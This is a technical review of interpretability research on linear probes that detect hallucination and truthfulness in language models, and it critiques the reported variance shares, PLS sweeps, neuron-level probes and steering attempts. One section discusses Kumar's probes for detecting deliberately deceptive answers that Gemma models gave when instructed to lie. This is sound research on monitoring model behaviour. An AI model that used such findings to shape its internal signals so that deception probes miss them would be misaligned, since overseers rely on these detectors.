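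Poulis and colleagues measured the share of variance along the weight vector of a logistic regression probe. This share can be lower than the mean difference's on the same data, as in the two-dimensional example. They built nine tasks, each with true and false versions, and trained one probe per task. The figures below are for layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column gives the share for the direction with the most variance among those at right angles to the probe's.

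| Task | Truth direction | Widest perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|
| City is in country | 17.01% | 29.25% |
| City is not in country | 13.62% | 8.51% |
| Two city facts joined by "and" | 29.30% | 18.46% |
| Count matches among 2 cities | 3.28% | 11.63% |
| Count matches among 5 cities | 1.12% | 42.63% |
| Two counts among 6 cities | 1.06% | 34.75% |
| Arithmetic, one operation | 1.01% | 32.56% |
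| Arithmetic, two operations | 0.67% | 35.95% |
| Arithmetic, three operations | 0.49% | 28.17% |

The share still varies sixtyfold across tasks when the model, layer and method are fixed. It is largest for simple statements written from a single template, which can differ in little besides the city, country and truth value. In two of these tasks, the truth direction held more variance than any direction perpendicular to it. Poulis and colleagues took all three sets of simple statements from Marks and Tegmark.

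True and false statements can be easy to separate even when the variance share is small. Probes separated them almost perfectly both for counting among two cities (AUROC about 1.0) and for joined city facts, although the share for counting was a ninth as large. One-operation arithmetic and the double count had nearly equal shares, 1.01% and 1.06%, but when Poulis and colleagues plotted the activations along the two directions in the table, correct and incorrect sums were separable, while true and false double counts were almost indistinguishable.

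### Deviations from the correct-class mean

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest published case for a spectrum with several important directions. It examines five models that answer questions about images, and defines hallucination as answering "yes" when asked whether an absent object is in the picture. The questions come from the adversarial part of the POPE benchmark, which uses absent objects that often appear alongside the ones shown.

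They first looked for the parts of each model involved in these errors. For each question, they added noise to the image input, then restored the output of one attention or feed-forward block at a time to its original value and measured how far the answer recovered. Blocks with a larger effect on hallucinated answers form what they call the hallucination pathway, which ranged from 6 to 30 blocks.

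For each block in this pathway, they subtracted the average output for correct answers from the output for every hallucinated answer. They didn't centre the resulting deviations again, so the average shift stays in. From the singular values σᵢ of these deviations, whose squares play the part of variances, they computed the participation ratio:

PR = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴

If pᵢ is the share of variance on direction i, the participation ratio is 1/Σpᵢ². It is 1 when one direction holds all the variance and k when k directions share it equally. For example, if four directions hold 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the variance, the squared shares add up to 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42, so the ratio is 1/0.42, or about 2.4.

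The ratio weights large shares most heavily, so it can hide a long tail. Suppose one direction holds 60% of the variance and forty others hold 1% each. The squares add up to 0.364, and the ratio is 2.7, hardly higher than in the first example. But it takes 31 directions to reach 90% of the variance, instead of three. Liu and colleagues report both numbers, averaged over the blocks in each model's pathway.

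| Model | Blocks | Share of top direction | Participation ratio | Directions for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 6 | 69% | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| InternVL3-14B | 16 | 64% | 3.2 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12 | 63% | 3.1 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 20 | 56% | 4.9 | 31.9 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 30 | 45% | 6.8 | 28.6 |

They conclude that no model's hallucination signal is close to one-dimensional, and they use the spectrum to explain why intervening along a single direction had a limited effect.

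The spectrum doesn't establish this. A hallucinated answer deviates from the average correct answer both because it is hallucinated and because it concerns a different picture and object. In the last row of the invented example, a strictly one-dimensional signal held 4% of the variance, and topic and wording held the rest. A participation ratio of 3 could come from three hallucination directions, or from one direction plus ordinary variation between images. The top direction might not be the one that separates the classes.

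Liu and colleagues recognise this problem in the blocks that support correct answers, where they decline to interpret the same measurement because variation between images drives the spread. They give no reason to think the hallucination blocks are free of such variation. A useful control would be to compute the spectrum of correct answers around their own average in the hallucination blocks. If it looked much the same, the participation ratio would be weak evidence about hallucination.

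The sample is also narrow. The models hallucinated on 13% to 16% of questions, so a thousand questions yield at most about 160 hallucinated answers per model, all of one type. The measure covers only the outputs of selected blocks, while most text-only probes use the full hidden state, which is the sum of the outputs of every block up to that layer.

### Prompts can raise the share

The same model can also give the same statements different variance shares, depending on what the prompt asks. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, measured the share along the mean difference θ between true and false statements:

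R = (θᵀSθ / |θ|²) / trace(S)

S is the covariance matrix of all the activations in a dataset, with both classes pooled, and its trace is the total variance. Each of six topics from Azaria and Mitchell's true–false statements has its own S, computed from the last token's activations in the final layer of LLaMA2-7B-Chat. Each topic is centred on its own average, so the measure matches the second row of the table of choices.

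When Zhang and colleagues gave the model each statement alone, the share averaged 7.25% over the six topics. When they put the statement inside a question about its truth, such as "Is the above statement correct?", the average rose to between 8.75% and 15.13%, depending on which of ten wordings they used.

Prompts also improved detection on new topics. They trained a mean-difference classifier on one topic and tested it on the others. Its average accuracy was 56% without a prompt and between 69% and 77% with one. They report a correlation of 0.77 between variance share and accuracy, and propose using the share to choose a prompt. But that correlation includes the case with no prompt, which is lowest on both measures. Among the ten prompts alone, their published numbers give a correlation of about 0.56, which makes the share a much less reliable guide to which prompt will work best.

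The share may rise because true and false statements move further apart or because the rest of the variance shrinks. Shrinking is plausible here because, with most of these prompts, every text ends in the same words, which could make the last activations within each topic more alike. Because the question calls for an answer, the mean difference may also partly encode a coming "yes" or "no". It probably encodes more than that, since the more likely of the two words matched the label only 62% of the time, while the mean-difference classifier with the chosen prompt was right 75% of the time.

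The direction with the larger share of variance may not be the same direction as before. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained with and without a question about correctness, and the two weight vectors were almost perpendicular for simple city facts.

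## Classifiers given only one or a few components

To test how well a classifier does with less information, researchers can restrict it to the first *k* of an ordered set of directions and raise *k* until the AUROC stops improving. A variance share doesn't show how performance would change under such a restriction.

Published counts range from one dimension to several hundred. Much of that spread comes from how researchers ordered the directions, how strongly they penalised the full probe used for comparison, and how many labelled examples they had.

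### How much the mean difference recovers

Lee and colleagues compared the mean difference, computed on the training folds only, with richer classifiers. The table gives the AUROCs, averaged over three models and three datasets. The two shares are calculated from those AUROCs, with the best classifier set to 100%.

| Classifier | AUROC | Share of above-chance AUROC | Share of squared separation |
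|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference only | 0.834 | 74% | 34% |
| Mean difference plus four other directions | 0.891 | 87% | 55% |
| Two PLS components | 0.910 | 91% | 65% |
| Fisher direction with shrunken covariance | 0.920 | 93% | 71% |
| All dimensions, no penalty | 0.928 | 95% | 77% |
| 100 principal components | 0.929 | 95% | 78% |
| Five PLS components | 0.941 | 98% | 88% |
| All dimensions, L2 penalty | 0.952 | 100% | 100% |

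Lee and colleagues conclude that a single mean shift "overwhelmingly" dominates the signal. In the third column, one direction recovers about three quarters of the best probe's improvement over guessing, which seems to support this conclusion.

But near the top of its range, AUROC makes large differences in error rate look small. Given a random pair of one hallucinated and one correct answer, the mean difference ranks the hallucinated answer lower about 17 times in 100, and the penalised probe about 5 times in 100.

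Squared separation is a better unit for this comparison because it adds across independent signals. Under the Gaussian formula, the mean difference accounts for about a third of the penalised probe's squared separation, ranging from 29% on FaithDial to 40% on HaluEval-Dialogue. These shares are approximate because real scores aren't exactly Gaussian, but they are hard to reconcile with "overwhelmingly".

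The activations don't necessarily contain three such signals, though. The two classes have the same average along any direction perpendicular to the mean difference, so the four directions that raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.891 can't separate the class averages. They help a linear classifier by cancelling noise, as the suppressor does in the toy example.

The classes differ mainly in their averages, but the best probe relies heavily on directions other than the line between those averages. The first fact is weak evidence about how many directions encode hallucination, because the averages of two classes differ along one line in any dataset.

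Some of Lee and colleagues' figures conflict. Their table of subspace methods on TruthfulQA lists "Fisher LDA" at 0.834 and "MeanDiff" at 0.893. The 0.834 is the plain mean-difference projection's average over all three datasets; its average on TruthfulQA alone is 0.818. They don't explain why MeanDiff, which is named after the same projection, scores 0.075 higher than that TruthfulQA average. If 0.893 were correct, the mean difference would account for 64% of the squared separation on TruthfulQA instead of 34%.

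Unpenalised regression also has two reported averages, 0.928 and 0.950, over the same nine combinations. The lower figure looks more plausible because the gap between 0.928 and 0.952 is similar to the one Lee and colleagues found on instruction-tuned models, where they got 0.935 with a weak penalty and 0.957 with a strong one.

### Components chosen by variance or by label

Lee and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.795 on TruthfulQA with five principal components and 0.926 with five PLS components. The five principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance, did worse than the mean difference alone. It took 100 principal components to reach 0.925.

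PLS does better because it uses the labels. With two classes, its first component is the difference between the class means. PLS then subtracts the part of the activations that the first component's score predicts, and the second component is the direction in which the remainder has the greatest covariance with the labels. Later components repeat this step.

A classifier can do better with two or more PLS components even if the classes differ only by a single shift in their averages, because the later components may only help to cancel noise. In the two-dimensional toy example, one PLS component scores 0.86 and two score 0.96.

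Lee and colleagues present their two-component PLS probe as a test of the two-dimensional truth subspace that Bürger and colleagues described, but it is not a close one. Bürger and colleagues' second dimension captures whether a statement contains a negation, and Lee and colleagues' data have no labels for negation. The probe's second component is the direction that best corrects the first on that data.

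The same distinction affects Kumar's (2026) study of deception, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, which used four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The main dataset has 2,000 responses to factual questions, half written under a system prompt that asked for honest answers and half under one that asked for false answers. Kumar trained classifiers on the leading principal components of the activation at the response's last token.

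| Principal components | Lowest AUROC of the four models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.804 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.997 |
| 20 | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| 50 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

The first row shows only that the direction of greatest variance is a poor detector. Kumar takes it as decisive evidence against a single deception direction, but his ordinary logistic probe, which also scores activations along one direction, reached at least 0.998 on every model. The sweep does show that this direction lies mostly within the top 10 or 20 principal components, out of the 1,152 to 5,376 dimensions of these models.

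His label also differs from hallucination. In 29% to 41% of the responses labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite being told to lie. On the two models where he checked, the probe detected these correct answers about as well as false ones, so it was probably detecting the instruction to lie rather than the falsehood of the answer.

Kumar also reports that no component passed a test of statistical significance, and infers that the signal consists of many weak features, but the test can't support this inference. He ran principal component analysis on difference vectors, repeated it after randomly flipping their signs, and checked whether the real variances were larger. Flipping a vector's sign doesn't change its squared length along any direction, so the two analyses can differ only through centring, which removes the average difference from the real vectors and almost nothing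 from the flipped ones. The real variances should therefore nearly always be equal or smaller, however strong the signal. The ratios he reports for the leading component are between 0.80 and 1.00, as expected.

### A PLS curve that rises and then falls

Cho and colleagues ran the most extensive PLS sweep, training probes on 1 to 32 PLS components in each of 11 models, using TruthfulQA. The table shows six of the models. The last column gives the results for an ordinary penalised probe trained on every dimension.

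| Model | k=1 | k=2 | k=3 | k=5 | k=8 | k=32 | All dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.758 | 0.746 | 0.720 | 0.621 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.810 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.817 | 0.846 | 0.861 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.751 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.828 | 0.882 | 0.892 | 0.896 | 0.890 | 0.843 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.923 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.92 |
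| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.943 | 0.939 | 0.95 |

Classifier performance peaked at between 2 and 8 components for every model, then declined. Cho and colleagues infer that correctness occupies 2 to 8 dimensions. They argue that if it were spread more widely, adding dimensions should not reduce performance.

That argument can fail because the classifier has to estimate the best weights. Adding dimensions can then hurt even when all of them matter. In the 4,096-dimensional toy example, every dimension carried signal or helped to cancel noise, yet the estimated Fisher direction's score fell from 0.96 to 0.67 when labels were scarce.

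PLS is especially prone to this problem because it uses the training labels to choose each component. The early components capture most of the patterns that reliably relate to the labels, and later ones increasingly fit chance patterns in the training set. In GPT-2, the standard deviation across folds grew from 0.003 with one component to 0.034 with 32. Kumar chose principal components without using labels and found no comparable decline with up to 50 of them.

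The full probe also did better than the best PLS score in nine of the 11 models (all but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B), usually by 0.04 or 0.05. If a few PLS dimensions held all the useful information, a penalised probe on all dimensions would be unlikely to do better so often.

The evidence for needing more than one PLS component is much better than the evidence for any particular number. Across the 11 models, going from one component to two raised the AUROC by 0.034 on average, while going from two to the best number added only 0.010. The best number can also change between runs. Qwen2-7B peaked at five components in the main sweep, with an AUROC of 0.896, but at 12 in a separate run with a simpler procedure, with 0.929. In that separate run, the score at eight components was only 0.005 lower than at 12.

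The need for a second component may also be largely specific to TruthfulQA. Cho and colleagues repeated the sweep on three other datasets with Qwen2-7B. Classifiers given one component scored 0.963 on SciQ (science exam questions), 0.948 on FEVER and 0.902 on CommonsenseQA, compared with best scores of 0.967, 0.963 and 0.914. Using only one component therefore lowered the score by at most 0.015, compared with 0.087 on TruthfulQA. But these three datasets had only 300 to 600 examples each. With fewer labels, the later components are noisier, so the best score would occur at a smaller *k* even if the underlying signal were the same.

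### When two class means match a probe

Cho and colleagues also tried replacing the trained probe with a simpler rule. Inside an eight-component PLS subspace, they computed the average positions of correct and incorrect answers, then scored each new answer by which average it was closer to. In all nine models, this rule came within 0.02 of a logistic probe trained in the same subspace, and they conclude that the two averages suffice.

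Measuring distance to the two means in the full activation space, with standardised coordinates, gave AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.91. Measuring it in the PLS subspace instead raised the AUROC by 0.057 on average, which shouldn't happen if the raw line between the means already captured all the relevant information.

This is probably because PLS already corrects for some of the correlated noise, as a trained classifier would. Its standard coordinates are uncorrelated over the training data, so the line between the class means in those coordinates usually corresponds to a different direction in the original space from the raw mean difference, tilted to cancel some of that noise. In the two-dimensional toy example, the raw mean difference scores 0.86, the line between the means in PLS coordinates scores 0.93, and the Fisher direction scores 0.96. Cho and colleagues observe that modelling covariance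 gains almost nothing inside the subspace, as would be expected if PLS has already corrected for most of the covariance.

It is less clear whether two means also match a probe trained on all dimensions, because Cho and colleagues report different scores for their linear probe. On GPT-2, the probe scores 0.80 in their main results and 0.754 in a later comparison, where the two-means rule scores 0.777. On Gemma-2-2B, the probe scores 0.93 and 0.859, and the two-means rule scores 0.889. The two-means rule is a few hundredths below the probe's main results, but in the later comparison it scores higher than the probe on eight of nine models.

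Their small-sample evidence is easier to interpret. With Qwen2-7B, they fitted PLS and then the classifier on a limited number of labelled answers.

| Labelled answers | Two means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.638 | 0.636 |
| 25 | 0.780 | 0.785 |
| 50 | 0.827 | 0.825 |
| 100 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| 200 | 0.893 | 0.878 |
| 400 | 0.907 | 0.894 |

Both classifiers learned most of what they could from about 100 labels. Cho and colleagues say that 25 labels recover 90% of the full-data AUROC on GPT-2, but this overstates how much the classifier learned, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The 25-label score of 0.69 is about 70% of the way from chance to the full-data score.

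In Cho and colleagues' tests, linear discriminant analysis, which estimates the Fisher direction, scored only 0.549 on GPT-2 and 0.840 on Qwen2-7B without shrinkage. A single PLS component scored 0.719 and 0.842. They attribute the low scores to the Fisher criterion's sensitivity to differences between the two classes' covariances. Estimation error is a more convincing explanation. They trained on at most about a thousand examples, and GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, so the estimated inverse covariance would be very noisy. With shrinkage, Lee and colleagues' version scored 0.920, well above their mean difference.

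### Labels and penalties

Cho and colleagues recommend a few PLS components, but Lee and colleagues find that PLS performs worse than regression that uses all dimensions. The penalty and the number of labels explain most of the difference.

Both groups used logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which is stronger when a setting called C is smaller. Cho and colleagues set C to 0.1. Lee and colleagues tried a range of values on Qwen2.5-7B and found 0.001 best on all three datasets. Their full regression performed worse than five PLS components when it had no penalty but better when it had the strong one, with the same models, activations and labels.

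The number of labelled examples has a similar effect. Lee and colleagues found that three PLS components beat full regression with 200 or fewer labelled examples, while full regression did better with 500 or more. A classifier limited to a few components is less able to fit noise, which matters most when labels are scarce. With more labels, full regression can estimate the smaller corrections that those components leave out. Lee and colleagues had 4,135 to 20,000 examples per dataset, and Cho and colleagues used 640 to 1,280.

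Lee and colleagues' full probes may also have benefited from paraphrases of test answers in the training folds. But this leakage can't be the whole explanation, because Cho and colleagues kept such paraphrases together and their full probe still scored higher on most models.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) treats the number of components only as a way to prevent overfitting. Its probe detects responses that the supplied source doesn't support, using the activations of a separate "observer" model that reads the source, question and response. The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people marked unsupported passages, and averaged the activations over each response's tokens.

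A logistic regression fitted to the first 512 principal components reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 on 2,700 test responses, across four observer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Without any control on capacity, the probe scored 0.087 to 0.202 higher on its training data than on test data. With control, the gap was 0.009 to 0.013.

With 256 components, the AUROC was at most 0.007 lower than with 512, so the results don't show that unsupported answers occupy 512 dimensions. Keeping every dimension and tuning C worked slightly better than using 512 components, though the difference was within the 0.015 margin that Rathmayr and colleagues had set in advance. They describe the two methods as substitutes. After training, the procedure reduces to a single weight vector, so the deployed probe computes one dot product however many components they kept.

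### One axis on familiar, obscure and mixed facts

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026), an independent researcher, tested whether the gap between one axis and a full probe depends on the facts being tested. He built pairs of sentences that differed in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and labeled each sentence as true or false.

For each pair, he subtracted the activation for the false sentence from that for the true one. He then took the axis along which these uncentred differences had the largest total squared length. Swapping which sentence in a pair counts as true only flips the sign of that pair's difference, so it doesn't change the axis. The method still requires pairs written to have opposite truth values, and labelled examples to decide which end of the axis means "true". The axis nearly coincides with the mean difference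 if the same truth shift dominates every pair, but it may not if the pairs vary more in some other respect.

Vicidomini compared the axis with a penalised logistic probe at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping both sentences of each pair in the same fold. CounterFact, the source of the obscure facts, pairs true completions with false ones. The model produced the true completion for only 32% of 200 sampled CounterFact prompts.

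| Material | Pairs | One axis | Full probe | Gap | Share of squared separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts the model knows | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 | 45% |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 | 60% |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 | 13% |

The last column again comes from the Gaussian formula. To check how much the choice of layer inflated these results, Vicidomini shuffled the labels within pairs and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layer. For the common facts, the 200 shuffled scores averaged 0.588, and none reached the real score of 0.938.

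He concludes that a model represents known facts along fewer dimensions than unknown ones, but the evidence is weak. The gaps of 0.051 and 0.062 are nearly equal, and the first comes from only 45 pairs. The conclusion also reverses if the signal is measured by squared separation, because the axis then captures a larger share of the full probe's signal on CounterFact than on the common facts.

Vicidomini measured the gap on CounterFact in 14 models and says that within each family it falls as the model's knowledge increases. The two Llama 3.2 models fit this pattern, but the Gemma and Granite models don't. The instruction-tuned Gemma model scored slightly lower on knowledge than the base model (34% against 36%) but had a much smaller gap (0.007 against 0.098). The larger Granite model scored higher on knowledge than the smaller one (34% against 26%) but had a slightly larger gap.

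The drop on mixed material is much bigger. The model may encode truth along different directions for different kinds of fact, so that no single axis fits them all. Alternatively, the axis may have captured some other difference between the sentences that varied more than truth did. Adding the second direction from the same analysis raised the AUROC only from 0.638 to 0.651, so the full probe must be using directions that rank lower by size of difference. A comparison with the labelled mean difference would help to separate the two explanations.

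Vicidomini's polarity test shows that the second explanation is plausible. He wrote true and false versions of each fact, both with and without negation. An axis learned from affirmative sentences scored 0.981 on new affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, so it ranked nearly all the negated pairs backwards. The truth directions for affirmative and negated sentences had a cosine similarity of −0.415, a value at which Bürger and colleagues' formula predicts a reversal. Averaging the two directions gave a general truth direction that scored 0.954 on negated sentences.

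He then ran the unlabelled analysis on pairs of both kinds together. The leading axis, along which the pairs differed most, closely matched the polarity direction (cosine similarity 0.959) but not the general truth direction (0.157). A single direction could separate true from false in both kinds of sentence, but it wasn't the leading axis.

Punctuation can change the apparent dimension. Vicidomini ended every sentence with a full stop and recorded the activation there, so the last token was identical in both sentences of a pair. The AUROC was therefore exactly 0.5 before the first layer, and any later separation had to come from the model's processing of the earlier words.

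Removing the full stop made the last token part of the answer. Across six models, the average gap between the axis and the full probe then fell from 0.094 to 0.016. The axis was partly detecting which word came last, so the small gap does not establish that truth is almost one-dimensional. The average AUROC before the first layer also rose to 0.534.

Surface features of the answers could also affect probe scores in other paired-example studies. In Cho and colleagues' GPT-2 models, a probe at the earliest layer already scored 0.60 to 0.63 on TruthfulQA, which suggests that these features contribute to the score, although probes at later layers scored far higher.

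### Linear and nonlinear probes

If the boundary between hallucinated and correct answers were strongly curved, no single weight vector could separate them well, and the question of whether linear probes depend on one direction would be badly posed.

In paired examples, nonlinear classifiers seem to have very little advantage over linear ones. Lee and colleagues' neural network performed almost exactly as well as their penalised regression. In Kumar's experiment, a neural network scored 0.998 to 1.000, the same range as the linear probe, but that comparison is less informative because the linear probe was already almost perfect.

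Cho and colleagues tried several nonlinear classifiers inside the eight-component PLS subspace. Nearest-neighbour voting and a support vector machine with a curved boundary generally did slightly worse than the linear probe, which was a logistic regression. A method based on the convex hull of each class did up to 0.05 worse, although Cho and colleagues say all these methods fall within 0.02 of the linear probe. None of the nonlinear methods gave a useful improvement.

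They also tested whether each class contains several clusters, as it might if different kinds of error occupied different regions. On Qwen2-7B, one centre per class gave an AUROC of 0.913, two gave 0.886 and three gave 0.897. Letting the classes have different covariances gave 0.921, against 0.910 for logistic regression, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.04 across folds. Neither result suggests much structure beyond a difference between the class averages. However, PLS chooses its components by linear covariance with the labels, so it could have discarded a nonlinear signal before these tests.

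A nonlinear probe can also do worse because it is harder to train. Lee and colleagues ran a version of Azaria and Mitchell's neural classifier on the same activations as a penalised regression. The classifier scored 0.919 and the regression scored 0.952. Lee and colleagues' own neural network matched the regression, so the classifier's lower score probably reflects how it was trained and regularised.

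Lee and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Shize Liang and Hongzhi Wang (2025), whose neural probes beat linear ones at detecting hallucinations token by token as a model wrote freely. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different setting. This is plausible, since a probe that scores every token must handle many more contexts than one that reads only the end of a prepared answer, but they compared linear and neural probes only on paired examples.

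## Neurons and layers: a low-dimensional signal can be spread over many units

A signal can lie along a few directions and still be spread over many neurons, because a single direction can give a small weight to every neuron. Conversely, three neurons would span three directions if one responded to wrong dates, one to wrong names and one to wrong places.

Researchers use the word "neuron" for two things. The feed-forward block in each transformer layer turns the hidden state into a longer list of numbers (14,336 in Llama-3.1-8B), maps that list back to the original size and adds the result to the hidden state. Most of the papers below call the entries of the longer list neurons, but Lee and colleagues use the word for the coordinates of the hidden state.

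An invented example shows how one direction can involve thousands of neurons. A layer has 10,000 neurons, and each neuron's value is a shared signal plus noise of its own. Within each class the shared signal has variance 1, and its average is 1.25 higher for hallucinated answers. The private noise has variance 24 and is independent from neuron to neuron. Averaging *k* neurons divides the private noise by *k* but leaves the shared signal unchanged, so the AUROC levels off:

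| Neurons averaged | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 300 | 500 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The best probe uses one direction, with equal weight on all 10,000 neurons. No single neuron matters much, and a probe on any 300 of them does nearly as well as one on the whole layer.

The curve would look similar if every neuron carried some mixture of ten shared signals, because a few hundred neurons are enough to recover all ten. Good results from random neurons therefore show that many neurons carry the signal, but not whether it has one dimension or dozens.

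### Chosen and random neurons on medical questions

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found a curve of this kind in real models. They tested three medical models (BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and PMC-LLaMA-7B) and the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model answered about 21,000 questions from four datasets: MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, which contain medical exam questions, and two parts of PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. Experts labelled one part of PubMedQA, and the other was generated automatically. The researchers counted wrong answers as hallucinations.

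The probe read one layer's feed-forward neurons at the start of the answer, so it had to predict an error before the model had written the full answer. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked the neurons by how well each one separated the classes on its own, then trained logistic regressions on the top *k* neurons and on *k* random neurons.

| Model | Neurons in layer | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer |
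|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 14,336 | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 |
| Meditron-7B | 11,008 | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 11,008 | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14,336 | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 |

Selection helped mainly below about 50 neurons, and the two curves met by about 300. AUROC peaked between 300 and 750 neurons and then dropped. The whole layer can't contain less information than 500 of its neurons, so the drop probably comes from estimation error, as it did with too many PLS components. A stronger penalty might remove the drop.

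They also trained a probe with an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the summed absolute weights to the training loss and sets many weights to zero. The probe kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, or 15% to 27% of the layer, and scored about the same as the selected neurons.

Which neurons ranked highest depended on how the researchers measured activity. They used either the raw activation or CETT, which is the size of a neuron's contribution to the block's output relative to the size of the whole output. Probe scores differed by at most about 0.005 between the two measures, but the two lists of top 50 neurons had only one to four in common.

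The lists also changed with token position. The top 50 neurons at the end of the prompt and the top 50 at the start of the answer had an average of at most three neurons in common, and less than one in Llama. This overlap was only slightly larger than for random lists.

To check whether different neurons held the same information, Vankadaru and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA). This method takes two groups of neurons and measures how similar each pair of examples looks in each group. It then compares the two sets of similarities. If the rows of X and Y hold the two groups' centred activations for the same examples, the usual linear version is

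CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if the two groups arrange the examples identically, apart from rotation and overall scale. For the top 500 neurons at different positions it was between 0.86 and 0.95, and they concluded that the model expresses a consistent hallucination signal through different neurons.

CKA doesn't use the labels, and the components with the most variance dominate its score. Two groups of neurons could score 0.9 because both respond differently to exam questions and research questions, even if only one group carried any information about hallucination. The paper doesn't compare the selected neurons with random groups of 500, which would show whether the selected ones are unusual.

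### One component, or four datasets?

Vankadaru and colleagues' results for the first principal component look like strong evidence for a single direction. In the table below, the linear probe uses CETT scores at the start of the answer. The last column, calculated from the published hallucination counts, gives the AUROC of a detector whose only input is which dataset a question came from.

| Model | Variance share of first component | First component alone | Linear probe | Dataset alone |
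|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 63% | 0.773 | 0.807 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 74% | 0.774 | 0.791 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 77% | 0.763 | 0.768 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48% | 0.791 | 0.860 | 0.67 |

By the Gaussian formula, the first component accounts for 56% to 95% of the probe's squared separation, far more than the mean difference did in Lee and colleagues' data. The paper also lists a "non-linearity premium" of 0.006 to 0.069, which it describes as the gain from a more flexible detector. To within rounding, these figures equal the linear probe's AUROC minus the first component's, so they measure what a linear probe gains from the other directions and aren't evidence of a curved boundary.

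The mixture of datasets could explain most of the first component's success. Meditron got 74% of MedQA questions wrong but only 5% of the automatically generated PubMedQA questions. If the analysis used activations pooled across datasets, as seems likely, a component that separates exam questions from research questions would account for a large share of the variance and also predict hallucination fairly well. For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the first component predicted hallucination barely better than the dataset label did.

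In PMC-LLaMA, a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.768 at layer 3, and no deeper layer scored higher. This is also consistent with the probe relying largely on a superficial property such as question format.

Probes trained and tested within one dataset avoid this problem, and some did much worse. On MedQA, the largest dataset, they scored 0.586 for PMC-LLaMA, 0.582 for Meditron, 0.661 for BioMistral and 0.785 for Llama. Llama's probe also reached 0.859 on MedMCQA, so Llama has a substantial signal within datasets. The first component also fell furthest short of the full probe in Llama.

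Vankadaru and colleagues say they tested transfer between answer formats, but they report results for transfer between datasets, which differ in content as well as format. Probes trained on either part of PubMedQA scored between 0.47 and 0.59 on the exam questions, while probes trained on the exam questions scored between 0.41 and 0.86 on PubMedQA. Even between the two exam datasets, transfer was near chance for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, though it reached 0.76 and 0.82 for Llama.

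The study shows that many neurons carry whatever the pooled probe uses. It also concludes that these neurons share a few general signals about hallucination, but the evidence for this is weak because the best of it, the first component, may mostly reflect the dataset. Repeating the random-neuron and first-component tests within MedMCQA alone, using Llama, would test this conclusion much better.

### The attempt to control medical answers

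Vankadaru and colleagues then tried to change the answers by steering at the layer where detection worked best. They steered using the neurons with the highest CETT scores, the first principal component and the mean difference, and compared the results with steering using random neurons and unrelated directions. They computed the directions on training questions and tested them on a held-out 20%.

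Steering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on average, against 0.008 for random neurons, a difference of 0.004 (95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.010). Stronger steering didn't make correct answers reliably more or less likely. After correction for multiple tests, targeted steering had no significant advantage in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

This is good evidence that these interventions don't work, but weaker evidence that a hallucination signal exists and can't be controlled. A direction that mainly separates exam questions from research questions would be unlikely to correct an answer. Some tests also had little statistical power. Llama hallucinated on only 89 of the automatically generated PubMedQA questions, which leaves about 18 in the held-out set. The researchers say their result doesn't rule out that interventions on several layers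 or whole subspaces could work.

### Sparse probes on the hidden state

Lee and colleagues avoided the problem of mixed datasets by training and testing within one dataset at a time. They used an L1-penalised regression to rank the 3,584 to 4,096 coordinates of the hidden state, then trained an L2-penalised probe on the highest-ranked ones. The table gives averages over their nine combinations of model and dataset. The last column compares each probe with the full penalised probe, which scored 0.952.

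| Coordinates | AUROC | Share of squared separation |
|---|---|---|
| About 800, kept by the L1 probe itself | 0.942 | 89% |
| 200 selected | 0.933 | 81% |
| 100 selected | 0.919 | 71% |
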